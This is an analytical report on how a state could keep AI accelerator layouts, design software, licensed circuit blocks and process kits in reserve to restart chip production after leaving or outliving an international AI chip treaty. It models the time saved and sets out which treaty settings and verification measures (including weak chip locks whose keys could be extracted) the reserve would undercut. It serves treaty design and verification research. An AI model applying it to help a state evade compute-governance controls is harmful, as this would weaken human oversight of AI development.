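# Stockpiled AI chip designs and design tools as a way to break out of a treaty

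## What is a reserve of chip designs, and when would it matter under a treaty?

A design reserve is a store of chip layouts, design software, licensed circuit blocks and supporting files that a state keeps so that it could start making AI chips quickly after a treaty limiting them ends. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore tend to control the chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that house them. Because chip designs are computer files, a state could keep them even after giving up all of this hardware.

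A state could obey a treaty that bans making certain chips and still keep the finished layout of an AI accelerator, a chip built for the large matrix calculations that AI training and use require, on a government server. Inspectors in its fabs (the factories that make chips on silicon wafers) would count the chips produced and find no forbidden ones. Meanwhile, engineers could have already checked the layout against the rules of one of those fabs, so that it is ready to send. The state might have ordered the layout as insurance, or it might only have told its main chip company, in the week the treaty came into force, not to delete anything. Counting chips would not reveal the layout in either case. The layout's value depends on how much of the work of making a chip it replaces and on what the treaty leaves in place.

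### How an AI chip comes to exist

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. Design starts with the architecture, which sets out what the chip should do, what its main parts are and how data moves between them. Engineers turn the architecture into circuit code, which describes the full logic but not yet where anything sits on the silicon. They combine their own circuits with ready-made ones, known as IP blocks, licensed from suppliers.

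Engineers then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate the code into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer of the chip. Each layout is specific to one manufacturing process and must follow its process design kit (PDK), a set of files from the fab that describe its design rules and how its transistors behave. Throughout the design work, engineers simulate the circuit, scan the code for errors and formally prove parts of the logic, because a mistake that reaches silicon can require a new round of manufacturing. Once the layout passes its checks, the designer releases it to the fab, a step called tape-out.

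IAPS, citing people familiar with the industry, estimates that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. The gaps between generations of Google's AI accelerators are roughly consistent with this. Google deployed the second generation 27 months after the first, and the next two followed at 15-month intervals. These gaps are only a rough guide to design time, since one project can overlap with the next or start after a pause. Designing a chip from scratch also takes longer than revising an old design.

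After tape-out, a specialist plant makes the mask set, the patterned plates that the fab uses to print each layer of the chip. The fab coats a wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, and etches away the areas the pattern leaves bare. It then repeats the process for the next layer. The whole sequence takes hundreds of steps. The wafers then typically go to a different plant, which cuts them into chips, tests the chips and packages those that work.

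Packaging also joins an AI accelerator's processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2024, with six such stacks. Only three firms make HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The finished accelerators go into servers. According to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), a server typically holds four to eight accelerators, along with an ordinary processor, networking and cooling, and is about the size of two carry-on bags. Data centres hold thousands of these servers.

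The process is therefore easier to monitor after tape-out, when it starts to produce physical objects such as masks, wafers, memory stacks and servers instead of files. Making and housing these objects requires large, unusual buildings. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, a modern fab takes about three years, $10 billion and 6,000 construction workers to build. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s.

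In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rest much of their case for governing AI through hardware on the contrast between chips, which are tangible and come from very few suppliers, and data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and hard to control. A chip layout is also easy to share and hard to control, because it can be copied without the owner losing anything and stored without a special facility.

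Chip design leaves traces while it is under way. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people, and a government team designing a new accelerator would need engineers, software licences and a good deal of ordinary computing. A finished layout can be stored without any of these, though keeping it usable may require some of them.

### Breakout time and latent capacity

Breakout time is the time from a decision to leave or break an agreement to possession of a militarily or strategically useful quantity of what the agreement limited. The term is familiar from nuclear policy, but writers on AI use a different endpoint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures breakout time to the point when a group builds a superintelligence. Under a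 treaty on chips, breakout time ends earlier, when the state has enough accelerators installed and running. The state would still have to train an AI system on them, so an estimate of one interval can't be used for the other.

How many chips are enough depends on how many everyone else has. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 accelerators, and plans since then have involved hundreds of thousands. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The first few thousand chips from a restarted factory would matter very little against a stock of that size, but they might matter a lot if a treaty had removed it.

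A state has latent capacity if it could produce something a treaty limits but has not yet done so. A state that maintains this capacity on purpose, to keep the option open, is hedging. Both terms come from nuclear policy. For AI chips, latent capacity consists of working fabs, a supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), experienced engineers, and designs. A design reserve provides only the designs.

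*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic model of an AI pause between two rivals, gives a reason to track latent capacity separately from visible strength. Suppose the trailing state secretly resumes work. The leader's window for responding is

window = *T* − *ℓ*,

where *T* is the time the trailing state needs to catch up and *ℓ* is the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. With invented figures, a catch-up time of 18 months and a restart time of 6 leave a window of 12. If the trailing state has meanwhile installed more computing power and could catch up in 10 months, the window falls to 4, although the leader's visible advantage is exactly what it was. In the model this hidden capacity consists of chips already in place. A design reserve lies further back, because no one can train anything on a layout until a factory has turned it into hardware.

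A state needs a factory to turn reserved designs into chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that secret fabs cannot currently make frontier AI chips, because a plant that large and complex cannot feasibly be built covertly. So a reserve is of little use to a state that wants to cheat secretly while staying in the treaty. It helps a state that leaves openly or one whose treaty has expired.

A reserve of chip designs could matter when a state withdraws from a treaty or the treaty expires, which are both ordinary ways for agreements to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a treaty limiting the computing power used in training let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. A treaty on chips might use the same notice period. Four months is too short to design a leading accelerator from scratch, but a state with a finished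 layout could use the time to arrange masks and materials, then place its order when the notice expired. Finke also warns that under a fixed time limit, developers who are confident that nobody will renew the agreement can use the last part of its term to prepare.

### Three treaty settings

No treaty limiting AI chips is in force as of December 2026, and design reserves have had little direct study. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into 34 kinds, including fab inspections and satellite surveillance. None deals with stored chip designs or design software.

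The value of a reserve depends on what a treaty would leave running, and the proposals differ on this. In setting A, monitored production of AI chips continues. The MIRI draft takes this approach and would monitor each new chip from fabrication until it reaches a declared data centre. Production also continues in Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In that scenario, the United States and China jointly audit the chip factories and allow sales only to licensed customers.

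Under such a treaty, the designs of current accelerators are legal and in daily use. The designer has the layouts and the fab has the masks, so a state that withdraws does not need a secret copy. Its breakout time depends on how many wafers its fabs can process and how much memory it can get. The MIRI draft therefore focuses its precautions on factories. It allows a cap on yearly chip output, and it controls chip-making equipment more tightly than chips because a member might build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

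A reserve adds little in setting A, with one exception. The same draft restricts research into better AI chips, so if lawful designs stood still for ten years, a state that had secretly developed a much better one would have an advantage over its rivals. This would be harder than keeping old files, because the state would need a working design team throughout.

Growth in the permitted stock of chips matters more here. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of that plan, concedes that chips built during the deal become "dry tinder" if it collapses. It cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or significantly degrades within ten years. The estimate is a political judgement, and others could reasonably give a different figure, but it suggests that people who favour such a deal see its end as a real possibility.

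In Setting B, production of AI chips has stopped. The MIRI draft keeps this as a fallback in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Fabs would then close or make only other kinds of chips. David Krueger, an AI researcher, goes further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), where he proposes getting rid of advanced chips and the factories that build them.

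A reserve of chip designs would matter most if the factories that can make AI chips kept running under the treaty. Some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a fab that switched to phones would keep its machines, and its staff and suppliers would stay in practice. A state leaving the treaty would then still need masks, memory, advanced packaging and a chip design that suits the fab's process. Creating that design could delay production by a year or more, but with a reserve the fab could order masks at once. Memory may still be scarcer than designs, because a ban on AI chips would also remove the main market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its makers might shut their production lines.

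If the factories are gone, rebuilding them takes longer than designing a chip. Building one fab takes three years when the rest of the industry is there to equip it. Recreating the whole supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Designers could work during the rebuilding, so a reserve of designs would save little time unless design skills and software had also disappeared, which might happen over a ban lasting decades. Krueger also points out that making chips at TSMC's level depends on knowledge that no single employee has and that only the company as a team can apply. A stored layout does not contain that knowledge. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), still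 lists as open questions how far dismantling chips or chip production could lengthen breakout times and how states would verify that it had happened.

In setting C, fabs may make AI chips only if the chips have built-in verification features, such as circuits that report a chip's location or block forbidden uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one version, "compliance-locked" chips, and notes that the scheme can give technical assurance only after someone has found the fabs by less technical means. Inspectors would then have to check that the fabs build the agreed features into the chips, a task that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assigns to fab inspections.

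In this setting, the reserve consists of unlocked designs, meaning those without the features the treaty requires. Every accelerator design that predates the requirement qualifies, so every established chip designer would hold a reserve on the treaty's first day without preparing one. Fabs, memory plants and packaging lines would be busy, as they are under monitored production. A state that left the treaty could return to an unlocked layout as soon as it had the masks, provided its fabs still ran the process the layout was designed for.

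How much a departing state would gain from a reserve of unlocked chip designs depends on how good the locks on existing chips are. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper explains that present chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and using it to fake the chip's location. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a competent state. While locks remain weak, a departing state can break the ones on chips it already owns, which is quicker than manufacturing new chips from any design. If the locks were strong, manufacturing chips from the unlocked designs would be its main way to regain unrestricted computing power.

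## What must the reserve contain before a factory can start work?

A fab needs masks before it can make an accelerator, and the finished chips are useless without memory, packaging and software. A state with "a design" in reserve might have all the files needed to produce them, or only a written plan. The state also needs electronic design automation (EDA) software to change or recheck the design, rights to the IP blocks inside it, and the process design kit (PDK) of the fab that will make it.

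### The ladder of readiness

The design can be divided into seven stages of completion, each leaving less work than the one before. The first is an architecture document, produced by the chip company's architects. A team that starts from it can skip the early studies of what to build but still has to design every circuit.

The second rung is the circuit code, which engineers write in a hardware language such as Verilog. This code does not depend on any particular fab, so it is the form of the design that transfers best to a different factory. Much of the remaining work is verification, which means showing that the circuits do what the architects intended. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), an industry study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that verification takes 65% of the time spent designing an advanced chip. Engineers simulate the design on billions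 of test inputs. They also load it onto emulators, large machines that imitate the chip's circuits, and a flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation.

A reserve at this level should include the test files as well as the code, because without them an engineer who changes one circuit can't quickly find out what else the change has broken. The test files can run to millions of lines, and engineers often write them for one maker's emulator.

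The third rung is a verified netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Synthesis software produces it by translating the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for one manufacturing process. From this rung up, the design fits only that process. Software still has to position the gates and route billions of wires between them, a step called physical design that usually takes dozens of attempts to get right.

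The fourth rung is a signed-off layout for a specific manufacturing process. Before sign-off, engineers check that signals arrive on time and that power reaches every part of the chip. They repeat these checks for different combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. Kundojjala and colleagues count 20 to 30 or more combinations on a 3-nanometre process, where the layout must also satisfy over 25,000 design rules. Engineers also check that the layout matches the circuit. After tape-out, when the finished layout is sent to the factory, the designer has nothing more to do unless something changes.

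Before the fab can turn the layout into masks, software has to alter the shapes so that the right pattern prints. The features are so small that light distorts them on its way to the wafer. According to Electronic Design's *GPU Software Brings New Level of Speed to Fab Chip Design* (2023), the H100 needs 89 masks, and computing each one took up to two weeks on ordinary processors. Computing them one at a time could take more than three years, but fabs spread the work over tens of thousands of servers. Nvidia's software, which runs on its AI chips, cuts the time to eight hours per mask. A treaty that removed those chips might slow this step too.

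The fifth rung is the mask set, the first item on the ladder that isn't a file. Kundojjala and colleagues mention a price of $40 million for a leading-edge set. A fab with a usable set can start processing wafers as soon as its machines and materials are ready. But the corrections in the masks are made for a particular process. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond* quotes Nvidia as saying that a change in a fab's process often requires revising these corrections. Stored masks can therefore become useless while the layout they were made from is still good.

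At the sixth rung, a fab has already made the chip and engineers have confirmed that it works. Simulation misses some errors, which show up only in silicon. Correcting one means changing the layout and making new masks, which at the leading edge costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. A state at this rung stores the corrected layout and the test results.

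Computer work alone cannot get a design to the sixth rung, because someone has to make and test real wafers. The safest designs to keep are therefore those of chips sold before the treaty. A better accelerator developed in secret during the treaty would normally get no further than the layout or the masks, and some of its errors would remain undiscovered.

The seventh rung is the full product, which adds four things to the proven chip:

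- The package design sets out how the processor and its memory connect, how power gets in and how heat gets out.
- The test programs specify which signals the factory's test machines apply and which responses they should measure. Without them the factory can't separate working chips from faulty ones.
- The firmware is the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its memory and power.
- The compiler translates AI programs into instructions that the chip can run.

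A state that kept the layout but lost the firmware could make chips that never start. If it lost only the compiler, the chips would start, but engineers would have to write a new compiler before they could run AI models efficiently. A state that has everything on the seventh rung only has to manufacture the chips.

### Design software and its licences

Three companies hold over 85% of the world market for EDA software, according to Kundojjala and colleagues: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, part of the German group Siemens. For some steps, a single product dominates. Siemens's Calibre, which checks layouts against a fab's rules, has more than 85% of its market at advanced processes, and Synopsys's PrimeTime, which checks signal timing, has more than 90%. Fabs also specify which sign-off tools their customers must use. A government that controlled its own fab could waive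 that requirement, but its engineers would still need rule files written for whatever program they used instead.

Vendors have sold this software in two ways. Under a perpetual licence, as Synopsys describes it in its annual report for 2001, the customer pays once for the right to use a program and can pay yearly for updates and support. A time-limited licence covers a fixed period and expires unless the customer renews it. A state could in principle buy a perpetual licence for its reserve and use it twenty years later.

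Perpetual licences were once the industry norm. Vendors at first sold software preinstalled on computers, charging an upfront price plus 15 to 20% of it each year for maintenance. McLellan (2018), in *Why Did EDA Have a Hardware Business Model?*, a history on Cadence's website, recalls that these terms lasted for years after customers began buying the computers separately. Cadence then began offering three-year deals, an idea McLellan believes came from a manager who had noticed that people liked to lease cars to get a new one every three years.

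Vendors had good reason to prefer rentals, which made their income much more predictable. By 2018, McLellan writes, over 90% of a quarter's revenue came from orders already on the books. Rentals also prevented customers from keeping an old version without paying for maintenance, as many with perpetual licences did in downturns. In *EDA / IP Business Model Debate*, Nenni (2011), who had sold time-limited licences at the EDA company Avant!, recalls that vendors renamed their products to get more money out of existing customers. He calls perpetual licensing a "dead end business model" for the industry.

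Synopsys reported that time-limited licences made up 64% of its product orders in 1999 and 86% in 2001. Kundojjala and colleagues date the industry's move to time-limited licences later, to roughly 2005 to 2015. Both could be right, because one company's new orders can change years before the whole industry's revenue does. Either way, the perpetual licences that companies still own mostly cover software written for much older manufacturing processes.

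Software enforces a licence's time limit as well as the contract does. Under Synopsys's standard licence terms, the customer receives a licence key, a file that specifies the product, its version, how many copies may run at once and which computer is the key server. That server controls access to the software. The terms also forbid moving the server permanently to another site without approval or transferring the licence without consent, and they let Synopsys audit the customer. A government preparing to break out of a treaty might ignore these terms, but it would still have to bypass the key, and it would have no supplier to call when the software failed.

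A state cannot realistically stockpile perpetual licences for a complete set of current tools today. Cadence generally licenses its software for two to three years at a time, according to its annual report, *CDNS FY 2025 Form 10 K*. It licenses only a "small portion" perpetually, and those licences give no right to new technology. Synopsys (2026), in a quarterly report, describes similar terms for its EDA tools and calls timely updates "integral to maintaining the utility of the software licenses". Synopsys still sells perpetual licences for the simulation software of its subsidiary Ansys, which engineers use to study effects such as heat and mechanical stress. Vendors also sell emulators outright, because they are hardware. A state could therefore own some useful tools, but not enough to take a design from code to layout.

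A state can keep the software more easily by continuing to rent it. Engineers use the same tools to design AI accelerators and phone chips, so a company that makes phone chips under a treaty would have an ordinary reason to keep renting them. Renting only works while the vendor and its government allow it. In May 2025 the United States suddenly required export licences for EDA software going to China, though it dropped the requirement less than six weeks later.

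Engineers don't need to run the design software again on a finished layout if the fab still uses the process and rules they signed it off for, and if nobody changes the chip, its package or its memory. Synopsys's terms say that customers own the designs they make with its tools, so the layout is still theirs after the software licence ends. The fab needs its own mask-correction software unless it already has the masks.

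Any change to the chip requires the design tools, whether to fix a mistake found in the first wafers or to support a new generation of memory. The design steps also depend on one another. Kundojjala and colleagues point out that a team that replaces its synthesis tool must repeat placement, routing and every later check. A state that keeps only the layout avoids maintaining the software but must use the layout unchanged.

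### Soft and hard IP blocks

Designers license IP blocks from Synopsys, Cadence and specialists such as Arm and Rambus. A soft block comes as code, which the customer's own software turns into a layout, so the same block can be used in chips for different fabs. A hard block comes as a finished layout for one process, and the supplier or the customer must redesign it if the chip moves to another fab.

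The smallest blocks are standard cells and on-chip memories, which designers place on a chip in enormous numbers. In 2025 Cadence bought a business that supplies versions of them optimised for advanced processes at leading fabs. A state that lost its cell library could still send a finished layout to the fab, because the layout already contains the shape of every cell. But it would need a replacement library to make a new netlist from the circuit code.

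IP contracts usually cover only specific designs, so a licence for one accelerator would not normally cover its successor. Cadence generally licenses its blocks this way and, under some agreements, also collects a royalty on each product the customer ships. A supplier could sue over unlicensed production or refuse to help with a faulty block, and a commercial fab might not want to get involved. But once a hard block is part of a stored layout, the supplier has no practical way to remove it.

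The blocks that connect the processor to its memory and to other accelerators are the hardest to replace. Most logic inside a chip handles only ones and zeros, and software can generate it automatically from code. These interfaces must send electrical signals out of the chip at very high speed and recover them at the other end despite noise and distortion. Their performance depends on the exact behaviour of the transistors and on the wiring in the package. Engineers therefore design much of each interface by hand for one manufacturing process and usually confirm on test chips that it works.

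A memory interface has two main parts. The controller, which schedules reads and writes, is ordinary logic and can be soft. The physical interface, which drives the wires, is normally hard. In an accelerator it handles more than a thousand data wires for each HBM stack, and it must match both the HBM generation and a specific product from one of three memory makers. If these makers have moved on to a new generation by the time a treaty ends, they may no longer make memory that works with the old interface.

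The links between accelerators are just as necessary, because the work of training a large AI model is split across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. These links rely on circuits called SerDes, which combine many slow streams of data into one fast stream and separate them again at the other end. The newest SerDes that Kundojjala and colleagues mention carry 224 gigabits per second on each connection.

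Even the largest suppliers struggle to have these blocks ready for every process. Synopsys lacked finished blocks for Intel's 18A process while Intel was bringing it into production, and Kundojjala and colleagues report that Cadence won the early customers instead. The delay might reflect Synopsys's priorities as much as the difficulty of the work. Even so, Synopsys earns more than twice as much from IP as Cadence, and Intel has long been its largest customer. A government team starting from nothing would therefore probably find the task harder.

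Some large chip companies avoid this dependence by designing their own interfaces. Nvidia, for instance, developed NVLink to connect its accelerators. A state that wanted to store such a design would need the company's internal files as well as any blocks from suppliers.

### Why a layout belongs to one fab's process

The design rules in a PDK set limits such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between neighbouring wires. The kit also includes transistor models that designers use in simulation and rule files for the checking software. Fabs develop these kits with EDA vendors, starting about 24 months before production according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and give them to customers in confidence.

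Two fabs may advertise a 7-nanometre process and still have quite different design rules. Grunewald and Phenicie explain that these labels no longer correspond to any physical dimension on the chip and instead name generations, much as 4G and 5G do for phone networks. A layout made for one fab may place wires closer together than another fab can print them. Even if the second fab could print the layout, its transistors would switch at different speeds, so the signal timing would be wrong.

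To move an accelerator to another fab, engineers have to return to the circuit code. They translate it into the new fab's standard cells, obtain new versions of the hard blocks, and repeat the physical design and sign-off. The old netlist, layout and masks are of little use, and engineers may also have to revise the package. They can reuse the architecture, the code and most of the tests, so the move takes much less work than designing a new chip.

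Grunewald and Phenicie report that two Chinese accelerators, Huawei's Ascend 910 and Biren's BR100, relied on foreign fabs, which US export rules closed to Chinese AI chip makers in October 2022. After that, chip makers could not have used even a perfect copy of either layout from a reserve to make chips in China. The circuit code would have remained mostly useful, because engineers could adapt it to a Chinese process.

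Fabs also revise their processes and issue new versions of the PDK, so a reserve should include the version the engineers used at sign-off. A later team can then find out what has changed. A PDK does not help in rebuilding a lost fab, because it describes what the process can make but omits most of how the fab makes it.

### A worked inventory for the H100

The H100 is a useful example because its parts are well known. Its processor, the GH100, and five or six HBM stacks (depending on the version) sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC makes the processor on 4N, a process it adapted for Nvidia. The table lists what a state would need to restart production of this chip without redesigning it, and what it would need to correct or adapt it.

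| Item | Who supplies it | Form | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture document, circuit code and test files | Nvidia | Files | Engineers can't correct the chip properly or move it to another fab |
| Signed-off GH100 layout for 4N | Nvidia | File | Nobody can make new masks |
| Memory and chip-to-chip interfaces | Nvidia or IP suppliers | Files, with contracts for any licensed blocks | The processor can't reach its memory or other accelerators |
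| EDA software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Files, time-limited contracts and a physical key server | The old layout still works, but engineers can't change it |
| PDK for 4N | TSMC | Files under a confidentiality contract | Engineers can't check a changed layout |
| Corrected mask patterns | TSMC | Files | The fab must compute all 89 masks again |
| Mask set | TSMC or a mask plant | 89 physical plates | The fab can't print the chip |
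| Package and interposer design | Nvidia and TSMC | Files | The packaging plant can't join processor and memory |
| Test programs and matching test fixtures | Nvidia and its test suppliers | Files and physical objects | The factory can't tell good chips from bad |
| Firmware and compiler | Nvidia | Files | The chip doesn't start, or runs no AI models efficiently |
| Circuit board and server designs | Nvidia and server makers | Files | Finished chips have nothing to plug into |
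| HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Physical objects | The processor has no memory fast enough for AI work |

The memory stacks need their own fabs and are not part of a design reserve, so a state that stored every file in the table could still be unable to make accelerators.

No single company or country holds everything on the list. Nvidia is American, TSMC has most of its fabs in Taiwan, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. The US government could probably get the design files from Nvidia quickly, but it would still need a TSMC fab that runs the 4N process. Taiwan has the fabs and the masks, but Nvidia owns the circuit code and much of the software. An H100 reserve would therefore be most useful to a group of allied states that left a treaty together. A state acting alone would do better to store an accelerator design made for a fab on its own territory, even if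 the chip was slower.

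## How much time would the reserve save, and how quickly does it go out of date?

Suppose a state leaves a treaty with a stored accelerator design and a fab on its own territory. The design saves time only if the fab would otherwise have to wait for one. The time saved therefore depends on how long the fab needs to get ready and how fast engineers could design a new chip.

### A simple timeline model

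Let *D* be the time to design an accelerator from scratch, *r* the time to bring a stored design up to date, and *F* the time to make the fab ready. Production can't start until the state has both a design and a fab. If work on the two begins on the same day and runs in parallel, a state without a reserve waits for max(*D*, *F*), the longer of the two times, and a state with a reserve waits for max(*r*, *F*). Masks, wafers and packaging follow in both cases and take equally long, so they cancel out:

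saving = max(*D*, *F*) − max(*r*, *F*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* = 24 months and *r* = 4. If the fab needs 6 months, the state starts production after 6 months with a reserve and after 24 without one, so the reserve saves 18 months. If the fab needs 30 months, production starts after 30 months either way, so the reserve saves no time.

In the first case the reserve saves 18 months rather than 20, because the updated design has to wait two months for the fab to be ready. Cutting the update time, *r*, to zero wouldn't save any more. Keeping the reserve more current saves extra time only while *r* is longer than *F*, the time until the fab is ready, and no reserve saves any time once *F* is longer than *D*, the time needed to design a chip without one.

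*F* has to cover everything physical, including memory. Suppose the fab is running but the memory plants have closed and need 12 months to reopen and another 6 to make the first stacks. The processors don't need memory until packaging, perhaps 5 months after tape-out, so the memory delays production as much as a fab with *F* = 13 would, and the saving drops to 11 months.

The assumption that design and fab preparation run in parallel favors the state that has no reserve. Its engineers can write and test circuit code while the fab is being prepared, but they can't finish a layout until the manufacturing process has settled. For example, if the design rules are final in month 26 and the layout then takes 7 months, the new design is finished in month 33, even if the fab is ready in month 30. A stored layout for the same process could have gone to the fab in month 30, so the reserve saves 3 months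 where the simple model shows no saving. In the extreme case, where no design work can start before the fab is ready, the reserve saves *D* − *r*, or 20 months, however long the fab takes.

The truth is probably closer to the parallel case, since fabs share early versions of their PDKs long before production. The correction applies only if the fab brings back the process the stored layout was made for. If it brings up a different process, the stored design also needs a new layout and has to wait for the same design rules.

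So far the model assumes that the new chip works the first time, which is rare. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022. Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the drop since then is better established than the longer decline. The 2026 figure comes from 320 people working on all sorts of chip projects, not just accelerators.

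A failed first chip adds 6 to 12 months at the leading edge. If it adds 9, then when *F* = 6 the new design takes 33 months, and a stored design that has already worked in silicon saves 27. When *F* = 30, the new design takes 39 months and the stored one saves 9 instead of nothing. The designers have time to finish the new design before the fab is running, but they can't find the errors that only show up in silicon until then.

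The reserve would save less than nine months in some cases. Survey respondents can count a first chip as a failure even if it mostly works, and a state in a hurry might put such a chip into production anyway. Engineers who update a stored design can also introduce new errors, so only an unchanged design keeps the full advantage.

### Real design and fab times

Kundojjala and colleagues put the time from circuit code to tape-out at 12 to 24 months for chips on 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes, including 8 to 15 months for verification and 4 to 7 for layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, give 18 to 36 months for a new chip, with teams of hundreds who typically start from an existing design. They work for Verkor, which builds AI design agents and has some interest in making the ordinary process look slow. But the analyst firm Futurum gives a similar range in *Jalapeño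 in Nine Months*, which calls 18 to 24 months fast for a frontier accelerator.

Jalapeño is an accelerator that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom for running AI models. OpenAI (2026) reports nine months from initial design to tape-out. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring to the tape-out in November 2025. The longer figure is the better guide for a government that still had to recruit its team. That government would also need a company like Broadcom, which turned OpenAI's design into silicon.

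*F* varies even more. It is close to zero for a fab that already runs the right process, as fabs would under a treaty that allows monitored production. Global Semi Research describes a conversion in which TSMC is installing 3-nanometre equipment in part of an existing fab, aiming to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year. The conversion is quick because TSMC keeps the building and the workforce.

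According to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*, TSMC broke ground on a new fab, Fab 18, in January 2018 and reached volume production there in the second quarter of 2020, about 28 months later. Installing more than 1,300 machines took 8 of those months. TSMC had its usual suppliers and was already developing the process elsewhere, unlike a state rebuilding its industry after a ban.

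The table applies the model to these cases with *r* = 4, about the shortest time engineers could take to redo a layout. It leaves out failed first chips.

| State of the fab | Saving if *D* = 9 months | If *D* = 16 | If *D* = 24 | If *D* = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already running the process (*F* = 0) | 5 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Needs conversion (*F* = 12) | 0 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Has to be built (*F* = 28) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

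The time a reserve saves depends as much on the state of the fab as on the speed of the designers. For a team as fast as OpenAI's, a reserve saves about five months if the fab is already running and no time if the fab needs conversion.

### From tape-out to a stock of chips

OpenAI's engineers had been testing the finished Jalapeño chip for three months by late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, according to Shan and colleagues. Making the masks, processing the wafers and packaging the chips must therefore have taken about six months in total. SemiAnalysis puts the wafer stage alone at about three months on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and much longer at 3 nanometres, which Jalapeño uses. That leaves less than three months for masks and packaging.

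Memory takes at least as long to make as the processors. TweakTown, quoting the market research firm TrendForce, reports that HBM takes over six months to produce, from starting the wafer to final packaging. If a state ordered memory on the day it sent off its masks, the processors might be ready first.

It also takes a long time to go from the first chips to a large stock. Nvidia taped out its Rubin accelerator in October 2025 and began shipping systems about ten months later. OpenAI plans to raise Jalapeño production gradually over 2027, with most of the output coming near the end of that year, two years after tape-out. A reserve would do little to shorten this process. Stored masks would save a few weeks or months, and finished test programs and firmware would make the first chips usable sooner.

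To turn months into chips, take a fab that processes 15,000 wafers a month, which SemiAnalysis estimates for 3-nanometre production with ten of the most advanced lithography machines. The processor in a leading accelerator is close to the largest size such a machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. A standard approximation for the number of whole chips on a round wafer of diameter *d*, with chips of area *A*, is

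chips per wafer = π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*).

This gives about 60 processors for a 300-millimetre wafer. If half of them work (an assumption, since fabs keep their yields secret), the fab produces 30 good processors per wafer and 450,000 a month. An 18-month head start would then add 8.1 million accelerators, 40% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

This is close to a best case. The whole fab would have to make accelerators, which would need 2.7 million memory stacks a month at six per accelerator. Output would also take time to build up. If it rises steadily to the full rate over the first year, the state will have made 5.4 million chips after 18 months. Its lead will reach 8.1 million chips only once a state without a reserve would also have reached the full rate.

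A weaker chip industry would gain far less. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) mentions rumours of poor yields on large chips at Chinese fabs. With 3,000 wafers a month and a yield of 20%, such an industry would make about 650,000 accelerators in the same 18 months. That would still be enough for several of the largest data centres of 2025.

Patel and colleagues also predict that if the United States cut off foreign equipment and servicing completely, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, perhaps inoperable. They were arguing for tighter export controls, and nobody has tested the prediction. If it is roughly right, a state that left a treaty on its own and was cut off in this way would have only a few months of good production before its machines began to fail. A proven layout would let it make chips during those months, which it would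 otherwise spend on design.

### Why old designs take longer to revive

A proven layout starts with *r* near zero, because the fab can order masks immediately. *r* then rises with each change to something the layout depends on.

The manufacturing process is usually the first thing to change. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC began production on its first 3-nanometre process in late 2022 and on its successor, N3E, in mid to late 2023. The two have different design rules, so a layout for the first process was out of date within about a year, and redoing it for N3E would have taken another 4 to 7 months.

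Some revisions disrupt existing designs less. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* explains that customers can move a 7-nanometre design to the newer 6-nanometre process without changing the chip size, and get a better yield with fewer masks. A state that controls its own fab could also order it to keep the old process running, though it would have to pay for machines that might otherwise do more profitable work.

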